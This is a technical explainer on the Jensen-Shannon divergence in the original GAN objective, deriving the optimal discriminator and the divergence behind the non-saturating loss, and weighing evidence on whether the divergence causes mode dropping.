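# The Jensen-Shannon divergence in the original GAN and the modes it can miss

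## Background: the GAN game, divergences and modes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new samples that resemble a given dataset, most often of images. It trains two neural networks against each other: a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and proved that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator's task amounts to minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

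A well-known defect of GANs is that they often reproduce only some of the distinct groups in the data. Many researchers blamed the JSD, because a model too simple for two-peaked data can reach its lowest JSD by fitting the larger peak and ignoring the smaller. They often cited this as a reason to train GANs with a different divergence. It is harder to determine how much of this defect the divergence explains, partly because the complaint combines several claims that need different evidence.

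### The game

The generator $G$ is a function that turns random noise into a sample. Its input $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed, simple distribution $p_z$, usually Gaussian or uniform. Its output $G(z)$ has the form of a data point, such as the pixels of an image. Because $z$ is random, $G(z)$ is random too, and we call its distribution $p_g$. We can draw as many samples from $p_g$ as we like, but we don't have a formula for it, and the generator does not output the probability of a particular image. The distribution of the real data, $p_{\text{data}}$, is also known only through samples.

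The discriminator $D$ takes a data point $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues expressed the conflict between the two networks in a single value function:

$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big]}_{\text{real samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{generated samples}}$$

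The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, which is taken over data points $x$ from $p_{\text{data}}$ in the first term and over noise inputs $z$ from $p_z$ in the second. The first term is high when $D$ gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated samples values near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it, though the generator can affect only the second term.

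In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The 2014 algorithm draws a small batch of real samples and a small batch of noise, moves the discriminator's parameters a little in the direction that raises $V$, and repeats this $k$ times. Then it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's parameters one step in the direction that lowers $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, lead to overfitting. They expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly.

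"Generative Adversarial Nets" also suggests a second loss for the generator. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then nearly flat, so the generator gets only weak gradients. Maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead gives much stronger gradients at that stage. The original loss is now called the minimax loss, and the replacement is called the non-saturating loss. The JSD result applies to the minimax loss.

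Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, pointed out that the generator's loss makes no direct reference to the training data. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, so if the discriminator's gradient does not lead towards a neglected group, the generator has no other way of finding it.

### Modes, and how a generator loses them

A mode is a separate peak or cluster of a distribution. The standard example is MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where each of the ten digits counts as a mode. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), an overview of the field, contrasts a training run that produces all ten digits with a failed one that produces only sixes. The support of a distribution is the region where it has any probability mass, so the support of a generator that makes only sixes misses most of the support of the data.

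The failure is loosely called mode dropping or mode collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, described mode dropping as large regions having high data density but little or no generator density. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, said that "collapse" strictly means that a generator's samples have little diversity, at the extreme one image for everything, and "dropping" means that it ignores whole subsets of the data. They then used the words interchangeably, since in both cases the generator's support fails to cover the data's. A generator can also reach every mode but vary too little within each, for example by drawing all ten digits but each in only one handwriting. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) treats this as a separate failure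 that responds to different remedies. The dispute over the JSD is mostly about whole modes that are missing.

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, they warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of $z$ to the same $x$ and loses the diversity it needs to model the data. They advised keeping the two networks synchronized and, in particular, not training the generator for long without updating the discriminator. They did not connect the warning with the JSD. Two years later Goodfellow treated the phrase as a synonym for mode collapse. He reported that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common, as when a generator produces many images showing different views of the same dog.

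### Three measures of mismatch

The JSD is built from an older quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx,$$

with natural logarithms throughout. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, because the average runs over samples from $p$ alone.

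Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$, is an average over real data. Maximum likelihood, the traditional way of fitting a statistical model, minimises it. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$, is an average over the generator's own samples. Arjovsky and Bottou pointed out that forward KL becomes extremely large when the generator gives almost no probability to places where data occur, but it barely penalises samples that look like no real data. Reverse KL penalises those samples heavily but barely penalises a generator that misses places where data occur.

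The JSD compares each distribution with their equal mixture $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m)$$

The JSD is symmetric in the two distributions. It is also always finite, because $m$ has mass wherever either distribution does. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) gives its range as 0 to $\log 2$, about 0.693. If we pick one of the two distributions at random and draw a sample from it, the JSD is the average amount of information the sample provides about which distribution it came from. This is zero if the distributions are identical and $\log 2$, or one bit, if every sample reveals its source.

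### A coin that always lands heads

Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the model is a coin that always lands heads. The data have two modes, heads and tails, and the model has dropped tails.

- Forward KL is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1/2}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1/2}{0}$, which is infinite because of the tails.
- Reverse KL is $1 \cdot \log\tfrac{1}{1/2} = \log 2$, or 0.693. Tails do not enter the sum, because the model never produces any.
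- For the JSD, the mixture lands heads three times in four. The data's divergence from it is 0.144 and the model's is 0.288, and their average is 0.216.

The same coins show why mathematicians take the square root of the JSD when they want a true distance. A distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. The JSD between an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin is 0.693, but the two steps through the fair coin are 0.216 each and add up to only 0.432, so the JSD violates the inequality. With square roots, the direct route is 0.833 and the detour is 0.929, which satisfies it. Biau and colleagues credit Endres and Schindelin (2003) with the general result that the square root of the JSD is a metric.

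If the fair coin is among the available models, all three measures are zero only for that coin, so there is no need to choose between modes. That need can arise when the model is misspecified, meaning that the family of candidates does not contain the data distribution. Suppose the only alternative to the always-heads coin is a very thick coin that lands heads and tails equally often but sometimes lands on its edge, which the real coin never does.

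| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Thick coin, on its edge 1/3 of the time | 0.405 | infinite | 0.132 |
| Thick coin, on its edge 3/5 of the time | 0.916 | infinite | 0.274 |

In both versions, forward KL is lower for the thick coin and reverse KL is lower for the always-heads coin. Forward KL is mode-covering, meaning that the best fit spreads over all the modes even if some of its samples match nothing in the data. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that the best fit produces only realistic samples even if it misses a mode. The JSD is lower for the thick coin when that coin lands on its edge a third of the time, but lower for the always-heads coin when the thick coin lands on its edge three times in five. The two coins tie when the thick coin lands on its edge exactly half the time. Whether minimising the JSD drops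 a mode therefore depends on how much probability a broad fit would put on outcomes that never occur.

Because the JSD lies between forward and reverse KL, its reputation depends on which of them it is compared with. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, judged that under misspecification the JSD behaves more like reverse KL than forward KL. He saw this as a merit because he wanted natural-looking samples and argued that maximum likelihood tends to produce implausible ones. By contrast, *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation* (2025) proposed the JSD as a remedy for mode collapse in a setting where reverse KL was the usual objective.

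### What "JSD fails on multi-modal data" can mean

The idea that the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in the original GAN can miss modes covers at least three claims, and each needs separate support. The *Generative Adversarial Networks* overview moves quickly from the vanishing gradient of the JSD to the one-mode fits of reverse KL, and gives those fits as a cause of collapse during training.

One claim about the JSD is that when the model is too simple for the data, the fit that minimises it ignores modes. Testing this requires computing the minimum, preferably without a discriminator. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) did this in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. They minimised the JSD directly from the known density, and the fitted Gaussian settled on one mode. A GAN that loses modes in training is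 much weaker evidence, because its training may never have reached the minimum. Theis and colleagues also cautioned that what GANs optimise in practice can be very different from the JSD.

How well the claim applies to real GANs depends on how simple the generator is. Biau and colleagues regard misspecification as the normal case, since the data are usually too complex for any member of the model family to match exactly. But a generator that can't match the data exactly may still be able to put samples in every mode. The coin example also requires that any generator covering both modes have a high divergence from the data.

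**The JSD gives no gradient when the distributions do not overlap.** If the supports are disjoint, the JSD equals $\log 2$ whether they lie close together or far apart, so a small movement of the generator's samples leaves it unchanged. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this and measured how completely a discriminator can separate real from generated samples and how much gradient then remains. The problem is not specific to modes, since it also occurs when the data has a single peak. The KL divergence does not avoid it either, because both of its directions are infinite when the supports are disjoint. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theory text, rightly attributes the problem to the local training signal and not to the ideal optimum, which is correct.

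**Training gets stuck although a perfect fit exists.** The generator could fit every mode and bring the JSD to zero, but training ends up somewhere else or keeps cycling. Fitting a single Gaussian to multimodal data cannot test for this, because a perfect fit is impossible. Relevant evidence comes from training experiments in which the data have a known number of modes, the generator can represent all of them, and researchers count how many it produces. Mathematical analysis of the loss surface and training dynamics also helps. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) takes this mathematical approach and suggests that mode collapse may be at least partly due to sub-optimal local minima.

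Even when training gets stuck in a local minimum, the divergence may be partly responsible, because the choice of divergence can shape the local minima. Li, Zhang and Farnia showed in *On Convergence in Wasserstein Distance and f-divergence Minimization Problems* that a mode-seeking divergence such as the JSD can lead to poor local optima on multi-modal data. To test whether the loss contributes to missing modes, an experiment can change the loss while keeping the networks, data and optimiser fixed. If the modes return, the loss played a part, but if they stay missing under several divergences, the cause is probably elsewhere. Goodfellow concluded in 2016 that the training procedure was at fault, because GANs with an approximate forward-KL objective also lost modes and generators often kept even fewer modes than the JSD would favour.

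## Proofs of what the two generator losses minimise

To link the original GAN to the JSD, we fix the generator, find the discriminator that maximises $V$, and substitute it into $V$. The result depends only on the generator and equals twice the JSD minus a constant. A similar calculation for the non-saturating loss gives a different divergence.

### The optimal discriminator

If both distributions have densities, we can write $V$ as one integral over data points:

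$$V(D,G) = \int \Big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big) \Big]\, dx$$

The second term was originally an average over noise inputs $z$, which equals the average over the samples $x = G(z)$.

Suppose the discriminator can be any function at all. Then its value at one point puts no limit on its value at another, and we can maximise the integrand separately at every $x$. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $y$ for $D(x)$. The quantity to maximise is

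$$a\log y + b\log(1-y), \qquad \text{with derivative} \quad \frac{a}{y} - \frac{b}{1-y}.$$

The derivative is zero when $a(1-y) = by$, which means $y = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this point is the maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If we toss a fair coin to choose between showing a real sample and a generated one, $D^*(x)$ is the probability that a sample $x$ is real. It is 1/2 where the two densities are equal and 1 where only the data density is positive. Biau and colleagues proved that no other discriminator reaches the maximum if $p_g$ is positive almost everywhere.

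### Substituting it into the value function

Let $C(G)$ be the value of $V$ when the discriminator is optimal. The denominator of $D^*$ is $2m$, where $m$ is the equal mixture of the two distributions, so $\log D^* = \log(p_{\text{data}}/m) - \log 2$. In the same way, $\log(1-D^*) = \log(p_g/m) - \log 2$. Averaging the first over the data and the second over the generator's samples gives

$$C(G) = -2\log 2 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

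Coins provide a check. Let the data be a fair coin and the generator a coin that lands heads three times in four. The optimal discriminator gives heads the value $0.5/1.25 = 0.40$ and tails the value $0.5/0.75 = 0.67$. Then

$$C = \tfrac12\log 0.40 + \tfrac12\log 0.67 + \tfrac34\log 0.60 + \tfrac14\log 0.33 = -1.319.$$

Adding $\log 4 = 1.386$ and halving gives a JSD of 0.034. Computing the JSD directly from the mixture, which lands heads with probability 0.625, gives the same number.

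It follows that $C(G)$ has a minimum of $-\log 4$, which the generator reaches only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, because the JSD is never negative and is zero only for equal distributions. This is Theorem 1 of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it concerns a generator that can match the data. If no generator in the family can, the formula for $C$ still holds, and the generator with the lowest $C$ is the one with the lowest JSD. The claim that the divergence itself favours dropping a mode concerns this second case.

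### What the convergence proof assumes

Theorem 1 identifies the best generator but does not show that training finds it. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this in Proposition 2. If the two networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of $p_g$ improves $C$, then $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* proves convergence using the convexity of $C$. For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in $p_g$, because $p_g$ enters the integral only as a multiplier. $C$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all discriminators, so it is convex and has no local minimum above the global one. The slope of $C$ at the current $p_g$ equals the slope of $V$ with $D^*$ held fixed. Small enough gradient steps against an optimal discriminator therefore lead to the global minimum.

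The convexity holds only if training updates $p_g$ itself, adding probability in one place and removing it in another. Real training changes network weights, and averaging two sets of weights does not produce the mixture of the two distributions. For example, if the target is a fair coin and the generator starts as a coin that always lands heads, moving probability to tails lowers the JSD steadily until the coin is fair. A generator that can produce only an always-heads coin or an always-tails coin has no such path, and its JSD is 0.216 either way. To prove that the best generator is unique, Biau and colleagues needed a related assumption, that their family of distributions contains every mixture of its members. Single Gaussians fail this condition, since a mixture of two different Gaussians is not a Gaussian.

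Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that real generators represent a limited family of distributions and that training optimises their weights, "so the proofs do not apply". They relied instead on the excellent performance of multilayer networks in practice.

Proposition 2 also relies on the unstated assumption that the averages in $V$ are taken over the true distributions, whereas training has only finite samples. Sinn and Rawat (2017) showed in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* that, with continuous distributions, a generated sample almost never coincides with a training example, so an optimal discriminator can return 1 at every training example, 0 at every generated sample and any value elsewhere. The best generator then only has to map the sampled noise inputs onto the training examples. Its output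 for all other noise inputs is arbitrary, so $p_g$ is not guaranteed to equal $p_{\text{data}}$.

Sinn and Rawat's analysis fixes the noise inputs as well as the data, while the 2014 algorithm draws fresh noise at every step, so in practice the finite training set is the more serious limitation. They also noted that networks of limited capacity, or discriminators not trained to the optimum, may avoid these extreme solutions, but both cases violate the other conditions of Proposition 2.

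### A weaker discriminator gives only a lower bound

Since $D^*$ maximises $V$, any other discriminator gives a lower value. Rearranging the formula for $C$ turns this into a statement about the JSD:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(V(D,G)+\log 4\big) \qquad \text{for every } D.$$

At each $x$, the correct probability $D^*(x)$ and the discriminator's estimate $D(x)$ each define a Bernoulli distribution. The bound falls short by the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over samples from the mixture $m$. A discriminator that returns 1/2 everywhere gives $V = -\log 4$, and so a lower bound of zero, no matter how bad the generator is.

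Training the discriminator raises the bound towards the JSD, which is useful. Training the generator lowers the bound, which can happen because the JSD falls or because the bound becomes looser. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) identified this as a problem with the minimax loss.

Fully minimising the generator's loss against a fixed discriminator can increase the JSD. In the coin example, the generator lands heads three times in four, and its optimal discriminator outputs 0.40 for heads and 0.67 for tails. If the discriminator is then frozen, each head contributes $\log 0.60 = -0.511$ to the generator's average loss and each tail contributes $\log 0.33 = -1.099$, so the generator minimises its loss by always landing tails. $V$ falls from $-1.319$ to $-1.759$, but the JSD rises from 0.034 to 0.216. Moving from three heads in four to one in two would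 bring the JSD to zero, but the generator goes well past that point because the discriminator does not change. The lower bound on the JSD is then $-0.187$, which is uninformative because the JSD is never negative.

This is why Proposition 2 requires an optimal discriminator at every step and its proof requires small updates. The 2014 algorithm uses a fixed number of discriminator steps, which may not keep the discriminator close enough to its optimum. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives a toy example, though for the Wasserstein loss. It has one real point, one generated point and a linear discriminator that must keep a fixed gap between its values at the two points. As the points approach each other, the discriminator needs larger weights to keep that gap, but the gradient that would increase them shrinks. The number of steps it needs grows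 without limit, so no fixed number is enough.

Some discriminators cannot approach $D^*$ however long we train them. Suppose the data fall on $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with equal probability, and the generator always produces $0$. It has dropped two of the three modes, and the JSD is 0.318. Let the discriminator be a logistic regression, $D(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta x)})$, which can detect only a difference in means. Here both means are 0. Any slope $\beta$ that helps it recognise the real points at $1$ hurts it equally at $-1$, so the best it can do is return 1/2 everywhere. The lower bound on the JSD is then zero, and the generator's loss against the best available discriminator is as low as it can be.

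*Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) makes the general point that if we restrict the discriminator, we should expect distributions other than the data's to minimise the objective too. In *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, Farnia and Tse (2018) described the minimax game in that case as minimising the JSD between $p_g$ and the nearest distribution that agrees with the data on the averages the discriminators can compute. This exact result requires the set of discriminators to form a linear space. For other convex sets, a penalty replaces the requirement of exact agreement. The functions that one neural network can represent usually do not form a convex set, so they extended the framework to combinations of several networks.

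A restricted discriminator can therefore leave modes missing, whichever divergence the loss would minimise with an unrestricted one. How much this matters depends on how close the available discriminators come to $D^*$. Biau and colleagues called the JSD interpretation "a bit misleading" because it assumes that every possible discriminator is available. They then proved that if some available discriminator lies within $\varepsilon$ of $D^*$ everywhere, the best generator in the restricted game has a JSD at most $c\,\varepsilon^2$ above the lowest possible, where $c$ is a constant. To illustrate the related result for finite samples, they trained small networks on 100,000 samples from a one-peaked logistic distribution. The JSD generally fell as they deepened the discriminator from two layers to five.

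Their theorem assumes that $D^*$ stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 for every generator in the family. This forces the generator and the data to have the same support, although they considered it a mild requirement. $D^*$ equals 1 wherever the data have some density and the generator has none. The theorem therefore excludes complete mode dropping by assumption and doesn't show whether a nearly optimal discriminator would prevent it.

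### The divergence behind the non-saturating loss

So far the generator has used the minimax loss. The non-saturating loss, $-\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]$, changes only the generator's step, and Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that it gives "the same fixed point". That is correct if the generator can match the data, but not in general.

Arjovsky and Bottou calculated the gradient of this loss at the optimal discriminator. The calculation starts by splitting the loss into two parts:

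$$-\log D = -\log\frac{D}{1-D} \;-\; \log(1-D)$$

At $D^*$, the ratio $D/(1-D)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so the average of the first part over generated samples is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$. The discriminator is fixed during the generator's step and does not follow $p_g$ as it changes, but this makes no difference to the gradient of this part. The discrepancy is the KL divergence between the new $p_g$ and the current one, which has zero slope at the current weights because it is at its minimum there. (The printed proof has the wrong sign in front of this discrepancy, which is harmless for the same reason.) The second part is the minimax loss with its sign reversed, and it contributes the gradient of $-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$. The generator therefore follows the gradient of

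$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g).$$

Arjovsky and Bottou took the JSD's negative sign to mean that it pushes the distributions apart, which they wrote "seems like a fault in the update". They also argued that the reverse KL term explains why GANs produce realistic images but drop modes, and that the JSD should not change this because it is symmetric.

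The worry about the sign disappears when we combine the terms. Written out in full, the expression is

$$\int p_g\log\frac{p_g}{p_{\text{data}}} \;-\; \int p_g\log\frac{p_g}{m} \;-\; \int p_{\text{data}}\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{m}.$$

In the first two integrals, $\log p_g$ cancels and leaves $\int p_g\log(m/p_{\text{data}})$. Turning the fraction in the third integral upside down changes its sign and gives $\int p_{\text{data}}\log(m/p_{\text{data}})$. Since $p_g + p_{\text{data}} = 2m$, the sum is

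$$2\int m\log\frac{m}{p_{\text{data}}} = 2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}).$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if $m = p_{\text{data}}$, which requires $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. So subtracting the JSD never gives an imperfect fit a lower value than a perfect one. For the coin that lands heads three times in four, reverse KL is 0.131 and twice the JSD is 0.068. The difference is 0.063, which matches the result of calculating $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ directly.

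Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that non-saturating training approximately minimises this divergence, which they named the softened reverse KL. (They multiply it by 4 where the formula above has 2, which does not change where the minimum lies.) The other half of Arjovsky and Bottou's interpretation still holds, because the combined divergence still penalises unrealistic samples much more than missing modes.

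The thick coin from the background section, for example, lands on its edge a third of the time. Its JSD from the fair coin is lower than that of the always-heads coin, so minimising the ideal minimax loss selects the coin that keeps both modes. The softened reverse KL is 0.262 for always heads and infinite for the thick coin, so minimising the ideal non-saturating loss selects the coin that drops tails. This second choice would be the same if both values were finite. If the real coin landed on its edge once in a thousand tosses, the softened reverse KL would be 1.41 for the thick coin and still 0.262 for always heads.

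The two losses can thus rank models of the same data in opposite orders, even with a perfect discriminator. Shannon and colleagues described such differences by how heavily each divergence penalises extreme mismatches. Every divergence considered here is an f-divergence, an average over $p_g$ of a convex function $f(u)$ of the ratio $u = p_{\text{data}}/p_g$. A ratio near 0 means the generator produces samples the data hardly contain, and a very large ratio means it rarely produces something common in the data. They assigned each divergence two "tail weights", $L$ and $R$, defined so that the second derivative $f''(u)$ behaves like $u^{-L}$ near zero and like $u^{R-3}$ for very large $u$. A higher weight means a heavier penalty on that kind of mismatch.

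| Divergence | Weight for unrealistic samples ($L$) | Weight for neglected data ($R$) | Has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1 | 2 | no |
| Reverse KL | 2 | 1 | no |
| JSD | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Softened reverse KL | 2 | 0 | no |

A divergence has an upper limit exactly when both weights are below 2. On this basis, Shannon and colleagues classified the softened reverse KL as mode-seeking and the JSD as neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering. The earlier coin comparison is consistent with this description of the JSD.

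These proofs assume that the densities exist. Arjovsky and Bottou state their theorem for continuous distributions, but argue elsewhere in the paper that neither images nor a typical generator's samples have densities. Shannon and colleagues assume that both densities are positive everywhere and acknowledge that GAN generators often violate this. They recommend adding noise throughout the generator, including at its output, which makes the assumption more realistic.

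### Two ways to differentiate the same loss

Poole and colleagues had already interpreted the non-saturating loss as a divergence in 2016, but they obtained a different formula. They substituted the optimal discriminator into the loss. Since $1/D^* = 1 + p_g/p_{\text{data}} = 1 + 1/u$, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[f(u)\big], \qquad f(u) = \log\Big(1+\frac1u\Big).$$

This is an f-divergence once we subtract $\log 2$, so that its value is zero for a perfect fit. Poole and colleagues concluded that the generator loss used in practice minimises a mode-seeking divergence rather than the JSD, and supported this by fitting a single Gaussian to a distribution with two peaks.

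Their formula gives the correct value of the loss at $D^*$ but not the correct gradient. In the formula, $p_g$ determines which samples we average over and also appears inside $u$, so differentiating the formula counts both effects. In training, the generator's step changes only the samples, because the discriminator is a separate network whose weights stay fixed during that step. Shannon and colleagues identified this as the source of the discrepancy.

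The same shortcut works for the minimax loss, where people substitute $D^*$ and then describe the generator as minimising the JSD. When the generator changes, $V(D^*,G)$ changes directly through the samples and indirectly through $D^*$. But $D^*$ maximises $V$ over discriminators, so a slight change in $D^*$ has no first-order effect on $V$, and the indirect part is zero. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020), a technical report, explains this using the lower bound. The bound touches the JSD at the current generator and is nowhere above it, so the two have the same slope there. The optimal discriminator does not maximise or minimise the non-saturating loss, so the indirect part does not vanish for that loss.

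The coins let us compare the slopes. Let the generator land heads with probability $\theta$, against a fair coin as data, and measure how fast each quantity changes with $\theta$ at $\theta = 3/4$:

| Quantity | Slope at $\theta = 3/4$ |
|---|---|
| Minimax loss, discriminator fixed at $D^*$ | 0.588 |
| $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ | 0.588 |
| Non-saturating loss, discriminator fixed at $D^*$ | 0.511 |
| $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,p_{\text{data}})$ | 0.511 |
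| Non-saturating loss after substituting $D^*$ (Poole and colleagues) | 0.777 |

Subtracting $\log 2$ from Poole and colleagues' $f$ and multiplying the result by $1+u$ gives the function for $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$. In effect, their version averages $\log(m/p_{\text{data}})$ over generated samples alone, while the correct version adds the average over real data. Shannon and colleagues found that the two divergences have the same tail weights, so the correction changes the exact minimum but not the conclusion about mode-seeking.

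They tested their derivation on a problem small enough to plot. The data came from an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, a narrow one centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.3 and a wide one centred at 2 with standard deviation 1. The generator was a single Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation both started at 1.8. They trained it for 4,000 generator steps, with five discriminator steps before each. The generator ended up approximately at the minimum of the JSD with the minimax loss, and at that of the softened reverse KL with the non-saturating loss. Both results held whether the discriminator was a small trained network or $D^*$ calculated exactly. This is direct evidence against the claim that the two losses have "the same fixed point" when the model is misspecified, though a discriminator has a far easier task in one dimension than with images.

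Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, raised broader objections to treating GAN training as divergence minimisation. They pointed out that a trained discriminator is a function of $x$ alone and does not adjust when $p_g$ changes, whereas $D^*$ does, and that the minimax generator minimises only the second of the two terms in $V$. Neither objection affects the gradient at the optimal discriminator, because the first term of $V$ does not depend on the generator when the discriminator is fixed, and the indirect effect through $D^*$ is zero. Both objections matter for larger steps, as the example of the coin that ended up always landing tails shows.

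*MonoFlow* better explains how the two losses act on individual samples. Both losses push each generated sample in the direction in which the log density ratio, $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_g)$, rises fastest, so samples move toward where data are more common relative to generated samples. The losses differ only in the strength of the push, which is proportional to $D(x)$ for the minimax loss and to $1-D(x)$ for the non-saturating loss. An obviously fake sample, with $D(x)$ near 0, gets almost no push from the minimax loss and nearly the full push from the non-saturating loss.

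If every sample could move independently, these strengths would affect only the speed of training, and Yi and colleagues proved that any positive strength eventually brings $p_g$ to the data distribution. But a generator's samples all depend on the same weights. When no change to the weights can follow every push at once, training settles where the pushes balance, which depends on their relative strengths. Two losses that push every sample in the same direction can therefore end at different fits.

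Yi and colleagues also trained generators on photographs of celebrities' faces with two other losses that increase with the density ratio, and both produced faces. One of these losses trains the generator to maximise the discriminator's output before it is converted to a probability. With an optimal discriminator, that loss has the gradient of reverse KL. A GAN can therefore learn to produce faces without any version of the JSD in its generator's loss.

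### Which loss GANs used

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, complained that critics of "standard GANs" often meant the minimax version, while most implementations used the non-saturating one. They found that the original GAN software contains both losses, but its published experimental configurations use the non-saturating loss. As far as they could tell, only the non-saturating loss is implemented in the code for DCGAN, an influential early convolutional GAN for images, and in the code released with a widely used 2016 collection of training improvements. Later GANs also used it, including StyleGAN, a 2019 generator of high-resolution faces. Biau and colleagues, whose theorems concern the JSD, used non-saturating generator steps in their numerical illustrations because they took the two losses to have the same minimisers.

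So most GANs in use did not minimise the JSD, even assuming a perfect discriminator, and GANs with a Wasserstein loss did not aim to. The known minima of the JSD under misspecification are direct evidence about minimax GANs. For the more common non-saturating GANs, the argument has to start from the softened reverse KL, which gives a stronger reason to expect missing modes.

Fedus and colleagues argued that GAN training need not reduce any particular divergence at each step. Part of their evidence was that the non-saturating loss has a large gradient for two widely separated Gaussians, where the JSD is almost flat. Shannon and colleagues replied that this is the gradient of the softened reverse KL, which is steep there, so the observation shows only that the JSD is the wrong divergence for this loss. Their reply does not support the divergence view when the discriminator is far from optimal,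 because the generator then follows the exact gradient of neither divergence.

Shannon and colleagues regarded the softened reverse KL as a good explanation of the mode-seeking behaviour that researchers often observe in non-saturating GANs, but their own measurement of StyleGAN gives only limited support. They plotted the discriminator's outputs for real and generated faces. If the generator neglected a group of real images, that group should appear as a separate peak or a long tail of images that the discriminator is very confident are real. The discriminator could easily tell most real images from generated ones, but they found no substantial mode-seeking or mode-covering. StyleGAN also used a gradient penalty on its discriminator, and such a plot can reveal only missing modes that the discriminator has learned to recognise.

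## Exact fits of one Gaussian to two modes

We can test whether the JSD itself favours dropping a mode by minimising it directly, without a discriminator. This works when the data distribution has a known formula and the model is simple enough for numerical integration. The usual test is to fit one Gaussian to data with two or more peaks.

The Gaussian fitted by minimizing the JSD can sit on one peak or cover both, depending on how far apart and how unequal the peaks are, so published versions of this test can show different results and still be correct.

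### The published fits

In the experiment mentioned in the background section, Theis and colleagues fitted their round (isotropic) Gaussian three times, minimising forward KL, the JSD and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD compares distributions through a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two points are. Theis and colleagues used a mixture of Gaussian kernels of several widths, which give high scores to neighbouring points and scores near zero to distant ones. The squared MMD is

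$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y,y')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent data points and $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the model. It is large when points resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble points from the other one.

Forward KL produced a broad Gaussian that gave every data point a reasonable probability but also put a lot of mass where there were no data. The JSD and the MMD each produced a Gaussian that fitted one mode well and missed the rest. Each search started from the forward-KL solution, which covered all the data, and random starting points led to the same optimum, so the one-mode fit did not depend on where the search began. It was also not specific to the JSD, since the MMD, which is not an f-divergence, produced it too.

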